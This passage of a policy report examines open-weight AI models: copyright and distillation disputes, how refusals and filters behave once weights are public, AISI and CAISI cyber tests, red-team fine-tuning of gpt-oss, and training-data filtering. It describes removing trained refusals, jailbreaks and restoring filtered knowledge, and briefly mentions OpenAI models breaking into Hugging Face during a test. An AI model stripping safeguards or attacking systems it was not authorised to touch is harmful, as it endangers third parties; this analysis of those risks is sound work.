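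The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, cites a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. It reports that the court found Suno had infringed copyright in six compositions by copying them for training in the United States, by memorising them in the model in Germany, by offering the model to the public, and through the model's outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

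The finding about offering the model could matter a great deal for open weights. The public could use Suno's model but not download it. If offering that access counts as communicating the songs to the public, a German host that sells access to an open-weight model with memorised songs faces the same legal risk. A developer that lets people download the model seems to face at least as much. But both rulings come from the same regional court, and higher courts may disagree.

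The EU's top court hasn't settled the matter. An adviser to the court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and it concerns a model's outputs rather than the contents of its weights.

### What Getty's appeal could mean for downloads

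In December 2025 the High Court let Getty appeal because the point of law had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The High Court's ruling gives British users of foreign models limited protection. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, it allows people to import a model trained abroad if the weights don't store copies of the work in question. The experiments on *Harry Potter* make it hard to say that Llama 3.1 70B meets this condition.

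CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that, if Getty wins, a model could count as an infringing copy because its developer trained it abroad on copyright works without permission. Getty's theory doesn't depend on memorisation, so it could apply to *Sandman Slim* as much as to *Harry Potter*, and to almost any large model trained on web text.

That outcome would affect open-weight models more than closed ones. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion enter the UK only when someone downloads them. When people use the web version, the weights stay on foreign servers, so presumably nothing is imported. A British company could then infringe by downloading a model that it could lawfully use through an API.

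Secondary infringement requires knowledge, so a company that had no reason to suspect a problem wouldn't be liable for it. A letter from a rights holder could change that, as might a widely reported judgment for Getty.

### The American cases

When Lemley and Cooper surveyed the cases in mid-2026, no US court had decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. Judges have rejected the cruder argument that every model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

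The main American dispute has been over fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use. The judge in the Meta case stressed that the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. A judge in Delaware rejected the defence in a case against Ross Intelligence, which had used headnotes from the Westlaw legal database to build a competing research tool.

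The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since ruled against Ross. It also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Developers of language models can still rely on the California rulings, but neither comes from an appeals court.

Even if training is fair use, distributing the trained model may not be. The copies a developer makes during training stay inside the company, and courts often treat such intermediate copies leniently. When a developer publishes the weights, the model itself is the product. Cooper and colleagues think this makes the comparison with training less exact but does not defeat the fair use defence. Z.ai could also argue that it gives GLM-5.2 away, but a company that sells access to the model would find it harder to call its use non-commercial.

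Courts ignore trivial copying, and when they decide what is trivial, they consider whether anyone can observe the copied work. Lemley and Cooper suggest that memorised text might count as trivial if a closed service's filters make it very hard to extract. This argument works poorly for open weights, because someone who has the weights can run them without those filters and choose whatever search method works best.

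### Why users could be liable

If an American court decided that GLM-5.2 contains a copy of a novel and that fair use doesn't protect that copy, everyone who copied the weights would also be copying the novel, even if the model never output a line of it.

The software company from the earlier example made one copy when it downloaded the model and another on each server that runs it. When it ships its fine-tuned version to law firms, it also distributes the novel if the memorised text survived the fine-tuning. A hosting company makes its own copies. The host's customers receive only answers, so copying is a concern for them only if an answer reproduces the novel.

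American law doesn't require a copier to know that it is infringing, so the company couldn't escape liability by saying it had trusted the MIT label. Statutory damages run up to $150,000 per work, but that maximum is for wilful infringement, which would be hard to prove against a company that didn't know the novel was there. A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies. The company couldn't delete only the novel instead, because nobody knows how to remove a text completely from a trained model without risking damage to its other abilities.

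Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, each of which a court could see as an unlawful distribution of *Harry Potter*. Statutory damages apply per work, not per copy, so a million downloads of one novel wouldn't produce a million awards against Meta. A developer faces a greater risk if its model has memorised thousands of different books.

Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, and it is hard to think of one. There are easier ways to get a free copy of *Harry Potter* than running a model with 70 billion weights. The harsher treatment comes from applying the law literally to a technology that people share by copying it.

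Users face less legal risk in practice than in theory. More than a hundred American lawsuits about generative AI were pending in mid-2026, but most challenged training, which users of a finished model didn't do. Authors would have to prove that the model had memorised each book, which makes it difficult to combine their claims in a class action. They would also probably sue the developer or a large host before suing users.

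A site that stores weights for download is in a different legal position from someone who runs them. The US Supreme Court narrowed internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). Hugging Face might argue that the same reasoning covers files its users upload. The ruling would be less useful to a host that copies the weights itself to sell access.

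### The allegations about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) identified the model as Claude Fable 5 in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios said Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

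He also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 processors in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these processors to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the claim is true, Moonshot may have broken export rules, but that would not show whether it distilled Claude.

Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft of American technology. Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

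There is little public evidence for the distillation claim. A day after the post, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's records of accounts and requests would be far more informative than similarities between the two models' answers, since Claude's answers also appear on the web and can end up in anyone's training data.

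The dates also limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Because of its withdrawal in June, it had been on general sale for at most about four weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. That is long enough to collect many answers for a late stage of fine-tuning, but it leaves little time for Fable 5 to have shaped the rest of the training. (Kratsios's broader claim about distilling "U.S. models" could include older ones.)

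Uren reported that two specialists with different interests doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's quality. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, didn't think the model's performance "can be explained away by distillation". His view carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, and would gain from restrictions on it. Nathan Lambert, who favours open models, thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that changes in training methods are making it less important.

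Both doubted how much American models contributed to Kimi K3, but neither denied that Moonshot distilled Claude. A company can break another's terms of service and gain little from it, so their doubts don't settle whether Moonshot did anything wrong.

### Can a developer's breach affect its users?

Suppose the allegation is true and a company that has never been an Anthropic customer downloads Kimi K3. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so the answer has to come from general principles.

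Anthropic's ban on training competing models is a contract term, and a company that only downloads Moonshot's model never agreed to it. Anthropic could sue whoever opened the accounts. It might also sue someone who had persuaded Moonshot to break the terms, but downloading the finished model does not amount to persuasion. A cloud company would be in a weaker legal position if it paid Moonshot for early access to its next model, knowing that Moonshot was still distilling Claude to make it.

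Copyright wouldn't help Anthropic much in the United States. Anthropic would have to own copyright in Claude's answers, which probably lack the human author that American law requires. It would also have to show that Kimi K3 contains copies of particular answers and hasn't just learned from them. Writers whose work was used to train Claude might have a better case. If Claude reproduced passages from a novel during the distillation, Kimi K3 could have memorised them too.

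Trade secret law is Anthropic's most plausible basis for a claim against a user of Kimi K3, and it best fits Kratsios's talk of stolen technology. In the United States, a claim can extend to someone who acquires a secret with reason to know that another person obtained it improperly. A large company would find it hard to claim ignorance after an accusation from the White House. But Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone who pays, so it would struggle to call them secret. It would need to identify something it had kept confidential, such as reasoning that customers never see, and show that Kimi K3 incorporates it.

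If Anthropic won a case against Moonshot, a court could order Moonshot to stop distributing the weights. That order wouldn't normally bind people who already had copies and played no part in the distillation, but they might have trouble getting updates.

The US government could disrupt users more than Anthropic could. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in response to the allegations. Sanctions could keep large American hosts from dealing with Moonshot, even if those hosts had never used Claude and nobody had proved the distillation.

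## What happens to safeguards against misuse once weights are public?

A hosted model may refuse to help with a break-in because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a filter on the server blocks the request. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filter. They can also change the weights, and the developer can't do anything about it.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

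GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, distinguishes safeguards built into the model from those applied in deployment. A developer can build in safeguards by leaving dangerous material out of the training data and training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. A provider that deploys the model can monitor what people ask and control who has access.

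The deployment measures depend on requests passing through the provider's computers, so none of them is in the weights file. A developer may publish its model with a classifier, a separate program that flags dangerous text, but someone planning an attack has no reason to run the classifier.

| Safeguard | Location | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | weights | travels with the file and takes effort to reverse |
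| Training the model to refuse | weights | travels with the file, but the user can remove it |
| Filtering prompts and answers | provider's software | stays behind, though a host can add its own |
| Monitoring and keeping records | provider's software and staff | stays behind |
| Checking identities and suspending users | provider's accounts | stays behind |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | provider's servers | affects only the provider's own copies |

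People who hold a model's weights can remove the refusals that its developer trained into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Developers can also protect against misuse by leaving some material out of training. Even without refusals, a model can't reveal what it never learned, so an attacker first has to teach it the missing material.

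### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can correct a weak safeguard in a closed model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5 with tighter limits. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but it can't delete the copies people already have, and anyone who wants to exploit the weakness will keep using an old copy.

Developers often don't know who has the copies either, so even a company willing to fix a fault in its copy may never hear about it. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

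The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer may test a model carefully and still miss an ability that someone brings out a year later with better tools or further training. The developer can then restrict the model if it is available only through an API, but can't undo a decision to publish the weights.

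### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen of them suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

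The seven-month figure comes from longer tests on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

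AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has only a few. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job, not because it lacks security knowledge. The simulated networks have no human defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its estimate is probably too reassuring in this respect. The estimate also applies only to hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a similar result for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's own index.

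Newer open-weight models have since overtaken GLM-5.2. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, just before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

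Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the strongest closed models are better than K3 mainly at keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks. But K3 solved part of a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that open-weight models had improved again. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June with restricted access, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro broke into a small simulated company in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model defeated AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models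 had recently compromised.

Ten attempts are enough to show that an ability Anthropic was restricting in June had become available to anyone with suitable hardware five months later, but far too few to rank the two models. AISI concludes that downloadable models have become more capable while the gap has stayed broadly the same.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as warning time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so the warning time for the current generation is short.

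### Refusals and biological risk

The refusals built into the leading open-weight models aren't very strong even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it didn't refuse any of ten technical tasks that involved developing an attack on a known software flaw. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent this kind of work either, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

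CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, so a wrong answer could count as much as a useful one.

In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own machine. The comparison fairly reflects what people encounter in practice. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so the tests don't show the worst case for that model.

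### Misuse outside the laboratory

Test scores measure only what a model could do for an attacker. Some of the clearest evidence of actual misuse concerns images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, reported that offenders were using open models to produce such images on their own computers, where no provider could detect it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that prompted one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands to run on infected machines. The malware reached the model through a hosting service, which could have cut off its access.

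Most reports of criminals using language models come from companies that run closed ones. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite cases of attackers using models to write phishing messages and exploits, and the reports they cite for this are OpenAI's own. OpenAI could document these cases because the requests went through its servers. Nobody keeps equivalent records for a model on a private machine, so a shortage of known incidents is weak evidence that people aren't misusing open weights. It isn't evidence that they are, either. (The Hugging Face break-in isn't an example, because OpenAI's own models carried it out during a test.)

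CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at the US military academy, published the first results of a benchmark that compares how models respond to requests relevant to terrorism. It found almost no guardrails on open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed. The test doesn't show that any group has used such a model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* deals with attacks that have not happened, and makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

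### The argument from marginal risk

Supporters of open release often argue from marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. If an attacker can find the same information with a search engine, get it from a closed model or use an existing hacking tool, they say, withholding a new open-weight model prevents very little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

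OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most biology evaluations. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had for its earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

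A controlled trial would provide the most direct evidence of whether releasing a model's weights adds risk. One group of novices would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with a search engine, a second would also have the open-weight model, and a third would have a closed model with its normal safeguards. If all three did equally well, the release would add little risk for that kind of task. If the open-weight group did clearly better than the other two, the argument that the release adds little risk would fail. Benchmark scores are much easier to collect, but they compare models with each other and don't measure what a person can do with a search engine alone.

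*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a point that favours the argument when a model can answer a dangerous question only if given the right document: the user could have found and read that document without the model. This point applies better to facts than to tasks. Someone who reads a manual on network security still has to carry out the attack, whereas K3.1 Pro can carry out a simulated one by itself.

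Comparisons with closed models can also make an open-weight release look less significant than it is. When CAISI measured hacking ability, it switched off the American models' filters to find out the most they could do, but ordinary customers don't get those versions. An attacker may therefore be unable to use the hacking ability of a closed model that scored higher, while having full use of an open-weight model a few months behind. Known jailbreaks narrow this difference, but a closed model's provider can respond to them.

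Comparing each release with existing models has a further weakness, which is that every more capable release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a large increase. In external biology tests, their modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Five successive releases with the same margin would add 15 to 25 points, and each developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

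How much risk a new open-weight model appears to add depends on which earlier model it is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores from Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%. By that comparison, K3.1 Pro added nothing to what was already available. But Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published three months earlier, scored only 33.3%. A developer that compares its model only with the latest rival will nearly always find that the extra risk is small.

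The benefits of open weights should be weighed against the risks. AISI lists privacy, adaptability, independence from a provider, and safety research that requires access to the weights, including some of its own. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems. But if an equally good open-weight model already exists, a hospital or a security team gains little from another one unless it is cheaper or easier to run.

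The argument was reasonably strong for gpt-oss, which was not much more capable than models anyone could already download. It is weaker for a release that gives the public a new level of hacking ability, and AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new networks.

### Testing a modified model before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make the model dangerous, as an attacker might. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues produced versions of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and had extra training in either biology or hacking. OpenAI didn't release these versions.

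The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the level it calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

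The hacking version hardly improved. It scored below o3 on every test and couldn't complete any of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management or stopping too early, rather than for lack of security knowledge. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b hadn't reached the High level in either field.

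Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison with other open-weight models. They gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other limits have the opposite effect, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and a different approach might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real task.

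The method is still useful, but the result for gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for newer models, so a developer needs to repeat the exercise for each one. A year after gpt-oss failed on every simulated network, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for worst-case testing that allows for malicious fine-tuning. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 didn't include such testing.

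### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Testing can reveal a danger but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, many researchers focus on the training data, because a model acquires most of its knowledge early in training and that knowledge is hard to remove later, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed anything that looked relevant to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword search. The strictest filter removed them all, about 8% of the total, while a milder one used a classifier to recheck some of them. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

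On the harder of two knowledge tests, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions related to biological threats, but showed no visible loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training. Harmless fine-tuning on general text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the comparison models.

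These results have important limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, far less computing than the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study could use. The tests measured factual knowledge through multiple-choice and similar questions, but real biological work requires more than facts. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment.

Filtering also failed, predictably, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the filtered models made good use of it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped here, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Teaching models false information about biological threats did not convincingly improve on filtering alone.

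Milder filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. Halving the documents on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, which may explain the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*.

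Later experiments support filtering but are still small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that process protein sequences instead of text, the largest with 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made the models worse at handling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging because most proposed safeguards have not yet been shown to work at scale.

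Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by suppressing unwanted knowledge during training. In a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker would need over 20 times as much text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone. They used ordinary medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. A commercial developer would have the harder task of removing only the dangerous knowledge while keeping ordinary medical knowledge.

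The most relevant commercial example is Moonshot, which said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release wouldn't advance what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The released model still scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3.

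One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Filtering is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can write excellent software without any knowledge of biological viruses.

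Other researchers are trying to train safeguards into finished models so firmly that removing them would take nearly as many resources as retraining. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls such approaches promising but early-stage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more pessimistic about "unlearning", which aims to delete knowledge after training. It says these methods have tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that very little further training has broken some of the best ones.

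### Releasing in stages, or not at all

Developers can also delay publishing the weights. Moonshot offered K3 through its API from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During that interval, AISI and CAISI tested the model and reported that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. Moonshot published the weights that month anyway. For K3.1 Pro, it planned a 12-day gap between API access and publishing the weights.

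A delay like this lets outsiders find problems while the developer can still cancel the release. It is of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand which results would make it cancel. Also, 11 or 12 days leave little time to retrain a very large model.

Withholding the weights keeps all the provider's safeguards in place, and Anthropic restricts access even to the hosted version of Mythos 5. But one company's restraint works only until another publishes a comparable model, which took about five months in the case of Mythos 5. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

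### What the MIT licence requires

The MIT licence doesn't require developers to do any of this before publishing a model, or require users to keep the safeguards they receive. It expressly permits modification, which includes removing refusals. Users don't have to run a filter, report misuse or install a corrected version. A licence that restricted use would at least put a malicious user in breach, though the developer might never find out.

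Even a careful company that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on contracts may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. The MIT licence allows it to ship the result to law firms without checking for this or telling them about it. The licence also doesn't oblige Z.ai to fix any faults it later discovers in GLM-5.2 or to warn anyone about them.

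## Who is liable for harm, and what does the law require beyond the licence?

More than a third of the MIT licence is a disclaimer in capital letters. Its first sentence offers the software "as is" and rules out all warranties, or promises about quality, including that the software is good enough to sell, suits the user's purpose, and infringes nobody's rights. The second sentence excludes the authors' liability for any claim, including claims in tort, the law on harm caused outside a contract.

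American sales law adds some warranties to a sale automatically unless the seller conspicuously disclaims them, which is why the MIT licence puts its warranty disclaimer in capitals. Courts are more reluctant to enforce the licence's next sentence, which excludes liability. In the UK, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Many American states don't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence, and German law doesn't let anyone exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance.

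Within those limits, the disclaimer can bind anyone who takes the model under the licence. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 for free, with the disclaimer included, would struggle to sue Z.ai over bad answers. This is probably true even if copyright doesn't protect weights and the company never needed Z.ai's permission, because Z.ai still warned it in the disclaimer not to rely on the model's quality.

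The disclaimer protects only the authors and copyright holders. A host that sells access to GLM-5.2, or a hospital that uses it with patients, needs its own protective terms.

The disclaimer can't bind someone who never accepted the licence. A patient harmed by the hospital's model hasn't received the file or agreed to anything, and the hospital can't sign away the patient's rights by accepting the licence itself. A court would therefore decide the patient's claim under ordinary law, as if the disclaimer didn't exist, and could still find that Z.ai isn't liable.

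### From the developer to an injured patient

Suppose a German software company fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to answer questions about medicines and sells the result to a pharmacy chain, which puts it in an app. A patient with kidney disease follows the app's advice to take a dose that is safe for most people, and ends up in hospital.

The most obvious party for the patient to sue is the pharmacy chain, which deployed the model. The chain owes its customers reasonable care, and a court would ask whether a pharmacist should have checked the model's answer.

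The software company chose the medical purpose and the training examples, so it should have tested the model on questions about kidney disease. Its contract with the pharmacy chain may determine which of them ultimately pays. Cooley warns that businesses running open weights themselves may also have no indemnity for inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. It recommends human review and written records of how they validated the model.

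Z.ai is the hardest of the three to sue. The patient would have to show that Z.ai owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the injury. Z.ai could answer that it published a general-purpose model and that another company turned it into a medical adviser. The patient would have a better case if Z.ai had known about a dangerous fault and hidden it, or had recommended the model for medical advice.

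American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product", whose maker can be liable without being careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but the parties settled before trial. China's highest court has chosen a fault-based approach for generative AI that is purely software, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Harm alone isn't enough for liability under that approach, although the court's official commentary raises the duty of care of developers and providers as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is harsher for AI in robots.

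If the software company compensates the patient, it may want to recover the money from Z.ai. The disclaimer matters here because the company did take the model under the MIT licence. The first business that turned the free model into a product will therefore usually bear the loss.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The patient's claim becomes much easier under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive, which member states implement through their own laws, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects no matter how careful they were.

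The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a law firm's client who loses money because a model missed a termination clause can't claim under it.

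Nobody can trace a wrong dose to particular weights, but the directive makes such claims easier to prove. A court can order the software company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.

The software company is a manufacturer. The pharmacy chain becomes one too if it puts its own brand on the product. Otherwise the chain is a distributor. It is then liable mainly if no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be found and the chain fails to identify one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

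Z.ai could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, say that posting such software in an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. A university laboratory that publishes a small model under the MIT licence is therefore not liable under the directive.

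Z.ai's position is less clear. It charges nothing for the weights, and the recitals' main examples of commercial supply are charging a price and collecting personal data. But the directive's definition of commercial supply includes supplying a product free of charge, and Z.ai sells API access to its models. Publishing the weights presumably brings in some of those customers. Moonshot would find it much harder to rely on the exclusion for Kimi K3, because Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a commercial agreement.

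The answer matters less to the patient than to Z.ai, because the patient has someone to sue in Germany either way. If a manufacturer builds excluded open-source software into a commercial product, the recitals make the manufacturer liable for defects in that software.

The German company could try to blame Z.ai. Someone who substantially modifies a product has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. That makes sense for a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so the company would struggle to show that the defect was in a part it hadn't affected. It would have a better argument if it had trained a separate adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

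Under the directive, no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the MIT disclaimer does not affect the patient's claim. Businesses have more freedom to divide the cost among themselves. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small software supplier. How far larger companies can rely on such terms depends on national law.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so Z.ai could also argue that the old directive, which didn't mention software, governs its weights. The company's medical product would still fall under the new directive if it reached the market in 2027.

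### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

The EU's AI Act regulates developers before any harm occurs, and it treats some open models more leniently than closed ones. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, publishing a model's weights for download qualifies as putting it on the market.

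The developer of such a model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Cooley explains that developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Qualifying developers outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

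The copyright policy must cover how the developer respects opt-outs, which are notices that rights holders use to reserve their works from text and data mining. The Commission's template for the summary has developers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual works. A novelist could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a certain site, but not whether it had copied a particular book. The MIT licence does not require developers to produce either document.

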